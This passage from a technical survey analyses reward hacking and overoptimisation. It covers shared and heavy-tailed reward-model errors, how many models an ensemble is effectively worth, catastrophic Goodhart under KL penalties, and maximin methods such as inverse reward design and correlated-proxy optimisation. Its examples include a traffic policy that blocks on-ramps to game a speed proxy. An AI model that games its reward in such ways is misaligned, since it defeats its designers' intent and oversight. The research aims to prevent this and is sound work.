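Hahami and colleagues allow for a different ratio between the two kinds of caution, and they suggest that a tuned λ may be compensating for badly calibrated models, whose disagreement doesn't match their error. The estimate of disagreement is also rough, since by their calculation the variance computed from five normally distributed scores has a relative error of about 71%. A large λ multiplies that error along with the signal, and a strongly optimised policy can gain reward from responses on which the five models agree by chance.

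## How shared errors and rare large errors survive each rule

Chance agreement is one way for an ensemble to overrate a response. Another is an error that every member makes, like the one on output C in the earlier example. To see how each rule treats such an error, write model j's score for a response as

rⱼ = q + c + uⱼ

where q is the true reward, c is the error that all the models share on that response, and uⱼ is the error peculiar to model j.

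| Rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Mean | q + c + mean of the uⱼ |
| Minimum | q + c + lowest uⱼ |
| Soft minimum | q + c + soft minimum of the uⱼ |
| Mean − λ × variance | q + c + mean of the uⱼ − λ × variance of the uⱼ |

Under each of these rules, adding 2 points to every model's score adds 2 points to the combined score, so the combined score includes all of the shared error c. This is why the habits that Eisenstein and colleagues found in whole ensembles persisted. The rules differ only in how they treat the part of the error specific to each model.

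Some errors affect several models but not all of them. If three of five models overrate a response by h and the other two score it correctly, the mean rises by 0.6h and the minimum stays the same. If three models underrate it by h, the mean falls by 0.6h and the minimum falls by h.

### How many models an ensemble is worth

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a preprint from August 2026, Afrin and Shihab work out how much error averaging leaves. Suppose that each of k models has errors with mean 0 and variance σ², and that the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The variance of the mean error is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

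Var(mean error) = σ²(1/k + (k − 1)ρ/k)

The effective number of models is the number of independent models whose mean would be equally noisy:

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

(Afrin and Shihab write J for k, and K for the n used below.) The mean error of five models with ρ = 0.5 has a variance of 0.6σ², compared with 0.2σ² if the models were independent, so the five are equivalent to about 1.7 independent models. A hundred such models would be equivalent to 1.98, and no number of them could be equivalent to more than 1/ρ = 2.

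The minimum is even noisier in this example. If the errors are normally distributed, its variance is about 0.72σ², with 0.5σ² from the shared part and about 0.22σ² from the lowest of the five separate parts.

Two groups measured such correlations in language-model judges, which are general-purpose models prompted to compare or classify texts. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten judges by prompting each of five open-weight models in two styles. These judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company.

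When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the panel's errors became more independent, and the effective number of judges rose from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of three frontier judges from different companies. The effective number measures only how far errors cancel, so a panel of independent but poor judges can still do badly.

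In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Together, the nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

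These figures come from right-or-wrong votes, so they are only a guide to the correlations between continuous reward scores. An average correlation can also hide how errors are distributed across judges, which matters for choosing a rule. Hossain and colleagues show that when errors are concentrated in a few judges, the measured correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable. Taking the minimum of the judges' scores would block such an error if it raised scores.

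### What disagreement cannot reveal

Designers often treat disagreement between reward models as a warning sign. If the models have no differing constants for the prompt, the average variance among their scores is

σ²(1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k

The disagreement and the variance of the mean error add up to σ². For errors of a given size, less disagreement therefore means a less reliable mean. With five models and ρ = 0, the mean error has a variance of 0.2σ² and the disagreement is 0.8σ². With ρ = 0.9, the figures are 0.92σ² and 0.08σ². The second ensemble looks far more certain, but its mean has more than four times the error variance.

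Afrin and Shihab also prove that no one can detect a shared error from the models' scores alone. If a quantity h varies between responses and averages zero over them, adding h to every true reward and subtracting it from every model's error leaves the scores unchanged, since q + h + (e − h) = q + e. Every statistic calculated from the scores also stays the same.

Suppose all the models score answers in list format 0.3 higher than the same answers in prose. Lists might make answers better by that much, or all the models might overrate lists, and the scores would be the same either way. To tell the two cases apart, designers need information from outside the ensemble, such as human checks, known answers or tests that run the code.

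Using another reward model as the outside check can also make the ensemble's shared error look larger than it is, because subtracting that model's scores adds the same noise to every ensemble member's measured error. If the outside model's errors have variance τ² and are independent of the ensemble's, the measured variance of the ensemble's mean error rises by τ², while the disagreement between members is unchanged.

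Two outside checks with independent errors would solve this. Designers can measure the ensemble's error against each check and take the covariance of the two measurements, which cancels the checks' own errors. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, the estimate was 1.626 with one check (τ² = 1) and 0.623 with two. But suitable pairs may be hard to find. Two held-out reward models from different families had a rank correlation of −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one was a poor guide to quality there.

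### How search magnifies the remaining error

The variance describes a typical response, but best-of-n selects an unusual one. Let z be the error in the ensemble's mean score, and suppose it is sub-Gaussian with parameter v, which means that E[exp(λz)] ≤ exp(λ²v/2) for every λ. Errors of this kind have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. For n responses and any λ > 0,

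E[max z] ≤ (1/λ) · log E[exp(λ · max z)] ≤ (1/λ) · log(n · exp(λ²v/2)) = (log n)/λ + λv/2

The first step uses Jensen's inequality, and the second replaces the largest exponential with the sum of all n. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log n / v), where it equals √(2v log n). The selected response's error is at most the largest of the n errors, so the same bound applies to its average overstatement, apart from any constant error for the prompt.

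If the errors are normal, v is simply the variance of the mean error, and the bound takes these values:

| Ensemble | v | n = 16 | n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | σ² | 2.4σ | 3.7σ |
| Five models, ρ = 0.5 | 0.6σ² | 1.8σ | 2.9σ |
| Five independent models | 0.2σ² | 1.1σ | 1.7σ |

With ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of models would lower the bound at n = 1,024 only from 2.9σ to 2.6σ, because the shared part of the error still has a variance of 0.5σ².

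The average loss in true reward, compared with the best of the n responses, is at most 2√(2v log n). The leading factor of 2 is there because the winner may be overrated and the alternative underrated. This bound is very loose. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations of 120 combinations of k, ρ and n, the average loss never exceeded 12% of it, while the overstatement reached 56% of its own bound.

### Audits with real reward models

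Afrin and Shihab's most careful test used five reward models: three built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma-2B and one on Mistral-7B. They evaluated all 31 combinations of these models on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each problem. They used a match with the known answer as the true reward.

With all five reward models, the mean selected a correct answer on 12 of the 120 test problems. The minimum, the disagreement penalty and a weighting chosen to reduce the variance of the combined error each selected one on 13, and the best single model did so on 9. A perfect selector would have done so on 44. The mean and the minimum differ by only one problem, which is far too small a difference to rank the rules.

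The benefit of using several models was clearer. Five models together selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. They also overstated the selected answer less. Every alternative to the mean except the variance-reducing weights overstated the selected answer more than the mean did.

An earlier audit used answers from two small language models and treated a held-out reward model as the true reward. Four reward models from three families counted as only about 1.5 independent ones. Using all four instead of one reduced the overstatement of reward by 33% for one language model and 46% for the other, but reduced the loss relative to the best available answer by only 10% and 16%. Part of that improvement may depend on which models were in the ensemble, since the audit tried only a few combinations. The contrast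 still fits the theory, in that an ensemble can overstate rewards less without choosing much better answers.

These audits are small. The generator in the main audit solved only 3% of the problems it attempted, and the reward models were old and small by 2026 standards. Afrin and Shihab also devised a certificate that uses labelled pairs of responses to bound the error without assuming normality. With 80 pairs, the certificate gave no useful limit in any of 855 cases, and they estimate that it would need about 100,000 pairs.

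When a search reacts to earlier scores, their bound applies only if the error remains centred and sub-Gaussian at each step. Policy training can break that condition by moving towards responses that the reward models misjudge. The sub-Gaussian assumption also excludes rare, very large errors, which are the main reason to consider a minimum.

### When one model is badly wrong

The result of a long search depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal or harmful to it depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the two. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out what this means for best-of-n when the true reward is bounded and the error is independent of it. With normal errors, the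 selected response's true reward approaches the maximum as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, it levels off below the maximum. With power-law errors, it eventually returns to the average true reward of a randomly chosen response.

The true reward may not fall back within any practical search. In the simulations, it began to decline before n = 512 when the Student-t distribution had 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at n = 512, although the theorem predicts an eventual decline in both cases.

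The following comparison of the mean and the minimum is a derivation from standard probability, and none of the experiments described here tested it. When the errors are independent and normal, the minimum ranks responses less accurately than the mean. Now suppose that each model's error exceeds a large value t with probability t^(−α). The minimum of k errors exceeds t only if all k do, which has probability

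(t^(−α))^k = t^(−kα)

The mean exceeds t if the errors add up to more than kt, and with power-law tails the likeliest way for that to happen is a single error of about kt. Any of the k models can supply it, so the probability is approximately

k · (kt)^(−α) = k^(1−α) · t^(−α)

Averaging makes large errors less frequent but leaves the tail exponent at α. With five models and α = 3, the mean's error exceeds 100 about once in 25 million responses, and the minimum's error does so about once in 10³⁰. The largest error in a search over n responses grows as n^(1/3) for the mean and n^(1/15) for the minimum. Searching 1,000 times as many responses therefore makes the largest error about 10 times larger under the mean and 1.6 times larger under the minimum.

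Tails that shrink like exp(−t^θ) with θ < 1 are heavier than normal tails but lighter than power-law tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the largest of n such errors grows at most like (log n)^(1/θ), which is (log n)² for θ = 1/2. By the same reasoning as above, averaging five independent models divides this (log n)² bound by about 5 in a long search, and taking their minimum divides it by 25.

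The minimum lacks this protection when models score too low. If negative errors have the same power-law tail, the minimum falls below −t with probability of about k · t^(−α), which is k^α times the probability for the mean. For five models and α = 3, the minimum wrongly rejects a response by a large margin 125 times as often as the mean does. In best-of-n this usually does little harm, because the search can choose another good response, but it does much more harm when good responses are scarce.

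The choice between the mean and the minimum depends partly on the length of the search. Suppose that each of five models independently gives one response in 1,000 an undeserved score so large that a fifth of it outweighs any real difference in quality. The mean picks such a response whenever one is present, which happens in 7.7% of searches with 16 responses and 99.4% of searches with 1,024. The minimum picks one only if all five models make the error on the same response, which happens once in 10¹⁵ responses. With 16 responses, the minimum adds noise to every choice to prevent a failure in about one prompt out of 13, while with 1,024 it prevents a failure in almost every prompt.

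These results hold only if the large errors are separate. If the shared part c has the same power-law tail as the separate parts, with α = 3 and five models, the chance of a very large error is about t^(−3) for the minimum and 1.04 · t^(−3) for the mean. Using the minimum instead of the mean then prevents only about 4% of the very large errors.

### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning usually relies on a KL penalty to limit the damage from reward errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0. If such a proxy has a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence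 from the reference policy below ε.

The proof constructs the policy. Choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of outputs scoring above t to g/t, leaving the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. These outputs score more than t, so the average reward rises by about g or more. The KL divergence is approximately

(g/t) · log[(g/t)/P(reward > t)]

With g = 1 and P(reward > t) = t^(−3), the factor g/t shrinks faster than the logarithm grows as t increases, so the KL divergence falls from 0.08 at t = 100 to 0.002 at t = 10,000. The policy gains at least about 1 point of reward in both cases, and at t = 10,000 it changes only one output in 10,000. If the probability is e^(−t) instead, the divergence is 0.94 at t = 100 and 1.00 at t = 10,000, so the divergence needed for this gain does not approach zero.

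If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy can't have a much better true reward. The proxy reward rises without limit while the true reward stays near its starting level, a result Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow during training with a fixed penalty, and that the failure is more likely if the designers hold the divergence at a set level.

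The theorem still applies to a minimum, because a tail of t^(−15) is heavy by this definition. In the example with t = 100, the construction needs a KL divergence of 0.11 against the mean of five independent models and 0.63 against their minimum, and both figures go to zero as t grows. The KL penalty depends on the logarithm of an output's rarity, so the minimum's advantage has little effect on it. The advantage matters more if training has to find the outputs by sampling, since the reference policy would produce such an output once in 25 million samples under the mean and once in 10³⁰ under the minimum.

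Another remedy is to change the measure of distance. Zhang and colleagues prove that limits based on Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL divergence as a limiting case, keep the expected reward finite for tails of the form exp(−t^θ). The order-2 divergence is the logarithm of the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the new policy's outputs, so a huge increase in one output's probability counts heavily. In the single-model example with g = 1, the order-2 divergence rises from 4.6 to 9.2 as the KL divergence falls from 0.08 to 0.002. Kwa and colleagues note that designers can also use a bounded reward, but a bound can distort the objective. Capping a trading system's reward, for instance, could give a large loss the same reward as a ruinous one.

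### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty goes to zero, if the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit. The failure theorem above does not require independence.

A proxy reward can be correct on average at every level of true reward and still fail when outputs are selected for high proxy scores. Suppose the true reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Outputs with a true reward between −1 and 1 have a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4, and all other outputs have no error. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from large errors, which only outputs in that middle range can have, so the true reward of the selected outputs tends to 0.

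Dependence between the error and the true reward can also make optimisation harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a case in which large errors are more likely when the true reward is low, and selecting for the proxy drives the true reward to its minimum. In their example a lighter tail makes this happen faster, so the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine how bad the outcome is.

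*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for when such a reversal begins. Suppose that correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have a lower mean μ_w and a larger standard deviation σ_w. The highest score among n answers of each kind is roughly its mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. Setting the two equal gives

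n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

When n exceeds roughly n*, the top-scoring answer tends to be wrong. If correct answers score 1 point higher on average, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, n* is about 7.

The formula also shows how much correlation between models can reduce the benefit of an ensemble. If all the spread in the scores is model error, averaging divides both standard deviations by the square root of the effective number of models, which multiplies log n* by that number. Five independent models would move the reversal from about 7 answers to about 22,000, but five models with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones and would move it to about 28.

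Measurements of real reward models point to errors that depend on the true reward more than to heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and Starling 7B-alpha. On 16,000 responses from a chat model, Starling's scores looked approximately normal, though the results for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. An adversarial search found a string with a score of 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model was so unlikely to write it that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model and raise the average score by about 0.02. Kwa and colleagues therefore attribute the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured to errors that depend on the true reward, though they concede that a stronger search might reveal heavier tails.

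Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of the responses was worse than average, and all six were in code generation. With Eurus-RM-7B, the correctness of the highest-scoring of n programs peaked at n = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32. With three other models, picking the higher-scoring of two programs was already worse than picking at random. One of these was Starling-7B, with which correctness had fallen by 16.5 points at n = 32. It is apparently the same reward model whose scores on chat responses had looked light-tailed.

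## Optimising for the worst reward in a set of possible rewards

Designers who cannot trust any single reward model can specify an uncertainty set U, broad enough to include the true reward, and choose the policy that does best in the least favourable case. Write J(π, R) for the return of policy π under reward function R, meaning its expected total reward. The objective is

max over π of [min over R in U of J(π, R)]

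and a policy that achieves it is a maximin policy. If the true reward is in U, the policy's true return is at least the value of this objective. If it isn't, the objective guarantees nothing. A larger set is therefore more likely to cover the truth, but it also makes the policy guard against more rewards that nobody intended.

### The weighted average behind a maximin policy

Suppose U contains m reward functions, R₁ to Rₘ. A weighted average of their returns is never below the lowest return, so minimising over the candidates gives the same value as minimising over weights w₁, …, wₘ that are non-negative and sum to 1. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, allows the maximum and minimum to change places:

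max over π of min over w of Σ wᵢJ(π, Rᵢ) = min over w of max over π of Σ wᵢJ(π, Rᵢ)

Both sides have the same value, v. The weights that solve the right-hand side are the least favourable, because no policy earns more than v under that weighted average. A maximin policy earns at least v under every candidate reward, and so at least v under the average. It is therefore optimal for that average.

The theorem requires that policies can be mixed, that a mixture's return is the same mixture of returns, and that the set of achievable returns is closed and bounded. A result in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) establishes all three for tasks with finitely many states and actions. A policy's occupancy measure records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The return is the sum of occupancy times reward, so it is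 linear in the occupancy measure. The possible occupancy measures are exactly the mixtures of the deterministic policies' occupancy measures.

Mixing matters in the earlier example, where three outputs score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two rewards. A policy that must always give the same output can guarantee only 0.4, but for any weights on the two rewards, some output has a weighted average of at least 0.5, so the two sides of the equation differ. If the policy can choose between (1, 0) and (0, 1) by tossing a fair coin, both sides equal 0.5, and the least favourable weights are 0.5 on each reward.

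Training on the least favourable weights can still produce a policy with a poor worst case, because a policy that is best for those weights need not be a maximin policy. Under equal weights, for example, a policy that always gives (1, 0) also averages 0.5, but its lowest return is 0. A KL penalty prevents this by making the objective strictly concave in the policy. The theorem still holds, and each set of weights then has only one best policy, so the best policy for the least favourable weights is the maximin policy.

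With a KL penalty, a maximin policy is the policy that designers would get by optimising a weighted sum of the candidate rewards if they knew the right weights. Those weights depend on the available policies and the units of the rewards, and they are not probabilities. Designers who have probabilities for the candidates have a reason to average with those instead. The theorem applies to policies, not network parameters. A neural network's return is not a concave function of its parameters, so training can stop short of the maximin policy.

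### Offsets, baselines and regret

As with the scores in an ensemble, a low enough constant added to one candidate reward makes its return always the lowest. Designers can avoid this by subtracting the reference policy's return and maximising the lowest gain:

min over R of [J(π, R) − J(π_ref, R)]

Alternatively, they can compare the policy with the best possible policy for each candidate reward. The shortfall is the policy's regret, and under minimax regret they choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Any constant added to a candidate reward cancels in both calculations.

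The following example has two candidate rewards and three policies besides the reference policy. The designer must choose one policy without mixing.

| Policy | Return under R₁ | Return under R₂ | Lowest return | Lowest gain | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| A | 4 | 3 | 3 | −2 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Maximising the lowest return selects A, maximising the lowest gain selects B, and minimising the largest regret selects C. Adding 10 to every return under R₂ changes the first of these choices from A to C and leaves the other two unchanged.

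The reference policy has a gain of 0 under every candidate reward, so the policy with the highest worst-case gain is at least as good as the reference policy under all of them. Minimax regret does not guarantee this, and it also requires a separate optimisation for each candidate to find the best policy to compare with.

Neither method corrects for units. If we divide every return under R₁ by 10, choosing by lowest gain gives C instead of B, and choosing by regret gives A instead of C.

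### Inferring the set from a reward that someone designed

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) derives the set of candidate rewards from the reward a designer wrote and the environment she wrote it for. In its example, a robot must reach a target, preferably along dirt paths and not over grass. The designer tests it in a world with no lava, and her reward gives no useful information about lava. A robot that takes this reward literally drives straight through any lava it meets.

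The method treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. If a reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w, and φ̃ is the average feature count of a robot that follows the written proxy in training, then

P(w is the true reward | the proxy) ∝ P(w) · exp(c · w·φ̃)/Z(w)

Here P(w) is the prior probability, c measures how competent the designer is, and Z(w) sums the exponential over all the proxies she could have written. In a world without lava, every proxy produces a lava count of zero, so the lava weight has no effect on the exponential or on Z(w), and its probabilities stay the same as in the prior. If the prior allows any weight from −10 to 10, a worst-case planner assigns each square of lava a reward of −10, even though the written reward did not penalise lava.

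The same reasoning applies to features that always occurred together in training. In one test, some squares looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another. The literal robot went to them because its reward relied on a single sensor, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified. The drawback is that the cautious robot would also avoid a new kind of terrain that was harmless.

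The offset problem also affects planning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding a fixed vector φ₀ to the features does not change the inferred probabilities. However, it shifts the score that a candidate reward with weights w gives each path by w·φ₀. This shift differs between candidates, so it can change which path has the best worst case. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan cautiously, and one of them, comparing a path's reward with the reward of some baseline features, cancels the shift.

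A planner can take the worst candidate reward for each state or for each whole path. The state-by-state version is more pessimistic because a different candidate can be the worst at each step. Suppose a path has two states, the first scoring 1 under candidate A and 0 under candidate B, and the second scoring 0 under A and 1 under B. The path's total is 1 under either candidate, but the sum of its worst state rewards is 0.

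### Rewards within an angle of the proxy

Karwowski and colleagues define the set geometrically. They treat each reward as a vector with one entry for each state and action, discard the part that cannot affect any policy's return, and include every reward of the same length within an angle θ of the proxy. Let η⊥ be the part of a policy's occupancy vector that is perpendicular to the proxy R₁. The worst reward in the set tilts away from R₁ by the full angle, in the direction opposite to η⊥, and the policy's return under it is

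cos θ · J(π, R₁) − sin θ · ‖R₁‖ · ‖η⊥‖

Dividing the objective by cos θ gives an equivalent one, J(π, R₁) − tan θ · ‖R₁‖ · ‖η⊥‖. The weight on the penalty ‖η⊥‖ rises from 0.18‖R₁‖ at θ = 10° to 5.7‖R₁‖ at θ = 80°.

The paper's main experiments test a simpler rule that stops optimisation early. As training moves the occupancy vector, the rule divides the increase in proxy reward by the distance moved, and stops training when this ratio falls below sin θ · ‖R₁‖. Training past that point would lower some reward within the angle θ of the proxy. With θ = 30°, training continues only while the proxy reward rises at least half as fast as it could in the steepest direction.

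In randomly generated tasks, including small grid worlds, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of runs. Early stopping prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The rule stops training when any candidate reward would begin to fall, even if nearly all the others, including the true one, would keep rising. If the designers set θ too low, the policy can in the worst case do as badly as one trained without the rule.

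### Rewards that correlate with the proxy

An angle treats all states alike, including those that the designers never thought about. *Correlated Proxies* instead requires the proxy to resemble the true reward where the reference policy goes. If a proxy R̃ and true reward R have standard deviations σ̃ and σ under the reference policy's occupancy measure, their correlation is

r = E_ref[(R̃ − J(π_ref, R̃)) · (R − J(π_ref, R))]/(σ̃σ)

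with returns scaled so that each is an average reward per step. In a traffic simulation, for example, the designers want short commutes and use average speed as the proxy. The two correlate under ordinary driving. A policy that optimises speed makes its cars block the on-ramps, which keeps the motorway fast and leaves other drivers waiting indefinitely.

Let L be the ratio of the new policy's occupancy to the reference policy's, for each state and action. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (L − 1)² under the reference policy. *Correlated Proxies* proves that

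(true gain)/σ ≥ (1/r) · [(proxy gain)/σ̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

where both gains are relative to the reference policy. Its training method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), therefore maximises J(π, R̃) − σ̃√(1 − r²) · √χ². A lower correlation calls for a larger penalty.

Penalising changes in occupancy helps prevent small changes in actions from accumulating. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that chooses slightly lower doses than the reference at every step can take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. With the best setting of each penalty, limiting the change in doses gave a return of −74,800, slightly worse than the reference policy's −72,600, while limiting the change in occupancy gave −47,600. For a language model that gives a single response, the two measures of change are the same.

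Chi-squared divergence, which is related to the order-2 Rényi divergence described earlier by the formula Rényi = log(1 + χ²), also penalises rare outputs more heavily than KL divergence does. Raising an output's probability from one in a million to 1% gives a KL divergence of about 0.08 and a χ² of about 100. In the language-model experiment, though, the advantage was small. The stand-in for true reward was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 without a penalty. Both penalties used the coefficients that gave the highest true reward, which designers could not identify in practice.

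### The worst correlated reward

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) take every reward with correlation r as the uncertainty set and solve the inner minimisation exactly. They use Lagrange multipliers, but splitting each quantity into uncorrelated parts gives the same answer more quickly.

Rescale the proxy so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and call it P. Rescale every candidate in the same way, which removes both the offset and the choice of units. Each candidate then has the form

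R = rP + √(1 − r²) · U

where U has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy and is uncorrelated with P. The imaginary opponent can choose any such U.

Write p for the new policy's average proxy reward, which equals E_ref[L · P]. Then L = 1 + pP + D, where D is the part of the change in occupancy that the proxy cannot explain. Since E_ref[L²] = 1 + χ², the variance of D is χ² − p². The policy's return under R is E_ref[L · R], and multiplying out gives

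rp + √(1 − r²) · E_ref[D · U]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last average is at least −√(χ² − p²), and it reaches that value when U = −D/√(χ² − p²). The opponent's best choice is therefore

R* = rP − √(1 − r²) · (L − 1 − pP)/√(χ² − p²)

and the policy's lowest return is

r·p − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − p²)

The worst reward penalises any behaviour that becomes more common under the new policy than the proxy reward accounts for. If the proxy accounts for the whole change in behaviour, χ² = p² and the policy keeps a true gain of rp.

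Suppose r = 0.5 and two policies have the same proxy reward, p = 1. The lowest return is 0.5 − 0.866 = −0.37 for the policy with χ² = 2, and 0.5 − 0.387 = 0.11 for the policy with χ² = 1.2. The reference policy scores 0 under every candidate reward, so only the second policy is guaranteed to improve on it.

For the same two cases, the bound in *Correlated Proxies* gives −0.45 and +0.10. It is looser, but setting either formula to zero gives the same condition for a guaranteed improvement:

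χ² < p²/(1 − r²)

Both bounds therefore certify the same policies as improvements. The exact version changes which of those policies scores highest and how heavily training penalises the rest.

### Results in five environments

Liu and colleagues tested their method on traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin treatment, a grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes, and a language model. They compared it with the reference policy and ORPO. They report worst-case returns in standard deviations of reward, leaving out paths that include states or actions never observed under the reference policy.

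| Environment | r | True return: reference | ORPO | Maximin | Worst case: ORPO | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin (thousands) | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

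The maximin policy has the better worst case in every row. Its true return is higher than ORPO's in the pandemic and insulin tasks and lower in the other three. In those three, its improvement over the reference policy is smaller than ORPO's by 25% in the traffic task, 27% in the tomato task and 35% for the language model. Part of that gap may come from tuning, since ORPO's setting was chosen using the true reward and the maximin method's was not. For the language model, an ensemble of reward models reached 16.12, less than either method.

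However, all the worst-case returns in the table are negative, while the reference policy's is 0. An exact maximin policy would have a worst-case return of at least 0, because the reference policy is always one of the options. Training therefore didn't find the maximin policy in any of the five environments, and the bound doesn't guarantee that any of the trained policies is an improvement. In traffic, the reported returns imply a χ² of about 80,000, but a gain is guaranteed only up to about 14.5. The true returns improved in all five environments, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

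The results also depend heavily on r. Liu and colleagues trained policies at nine values of r from 0.1 to 0.9 in four of the environments. In 23 of the 36 combinations, the true return was lower than the reference policy's. In the traffic environment, only r = 0.3 and r = 0.4 gave an improvement. Even with a cautious choice of r = 0.1, all four policies did worse than the reference. If the proxy's actual correlation is at least r, an exact solution can't do worse than the reference policy on the true reward, so failures at such low values probably reflect imperfect optimisation or poor estimates of L.

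If designers can obtain the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, they can estimate r directly and use the lower end of a confidence interval. Liu and colleagues also suggest minimising the largest regret over all values of r, but they leave this as a proposal.

Restricting the set of possible rewards can reduce the true return lost to caution. In a second version, the candidates are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and acceleration, with non-negative weights. The resulting policy's true return was −675 in traffic and −9.90 in the pandemic task, better than the general maximin policy's in both. Its worst case over weighted sums of the proxy's features was positive, at 0.20 and 0.65. Those figures fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the evaluation used the true reward's features, some of which the proxy lacked. The guarantee therefore covers only the features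 that the designers thought to include.

### Where the reference policy never goes

If the reference policy never visits a state, the reward there does not affect the correlation r. The opponent can therefore make that reward arbitrarily low, so the worst-case return of any policy that visits the state has no lower limit. Both bounds exclude such policies by assumption. An exact maximin policy would never enter those states, even if they contained the best available behaviour.

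In practice, training has to estimate L with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. If the discriminator has seen too little of a rare state, it can underestimate L and let the policy exploit that state. Liu and colleagues found that the original ORPO trained its discriminator too briefly. More training cut the traffic policy's time in unvisited states by about half, and the maximin policy was never seen in those states.

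Even a little time in unvisited states can affect a policy's worst-case reward more than the rest of its behaviour. In the tomato task, the ORPO policy spent 0.025% of its time in such states, and the maximin policy 0.001%. If the reward there could be as low as −100,000, these visits would lower ORPO's worst case from about −1.5 to −26.5 and the maximin policy's from −1.4 to −2.4. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, the discriminator found no unvisited states for any policy, though Liu and colleagues caution that it may have missed them.

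### Pessimism in learning from preferences

Comparison data have the same kind of gap. They reveal little about responses that rarely appear in them, and the rewards that fit the data can disagree widely there. One remedy is to optimise a pessimistic reward R⁻ that, with high probability, never exceeds the true reward R*. Let V(π) be the average true reward minus the KL penalty, and V⁻(π) the same quantity with R⁻. If π_out maximises V⁻, then for any other policy π

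V(π_out) ≥ V⁻(π_out) ≥ V⁻(π) = V(π) − E_π[R* − R⁻]

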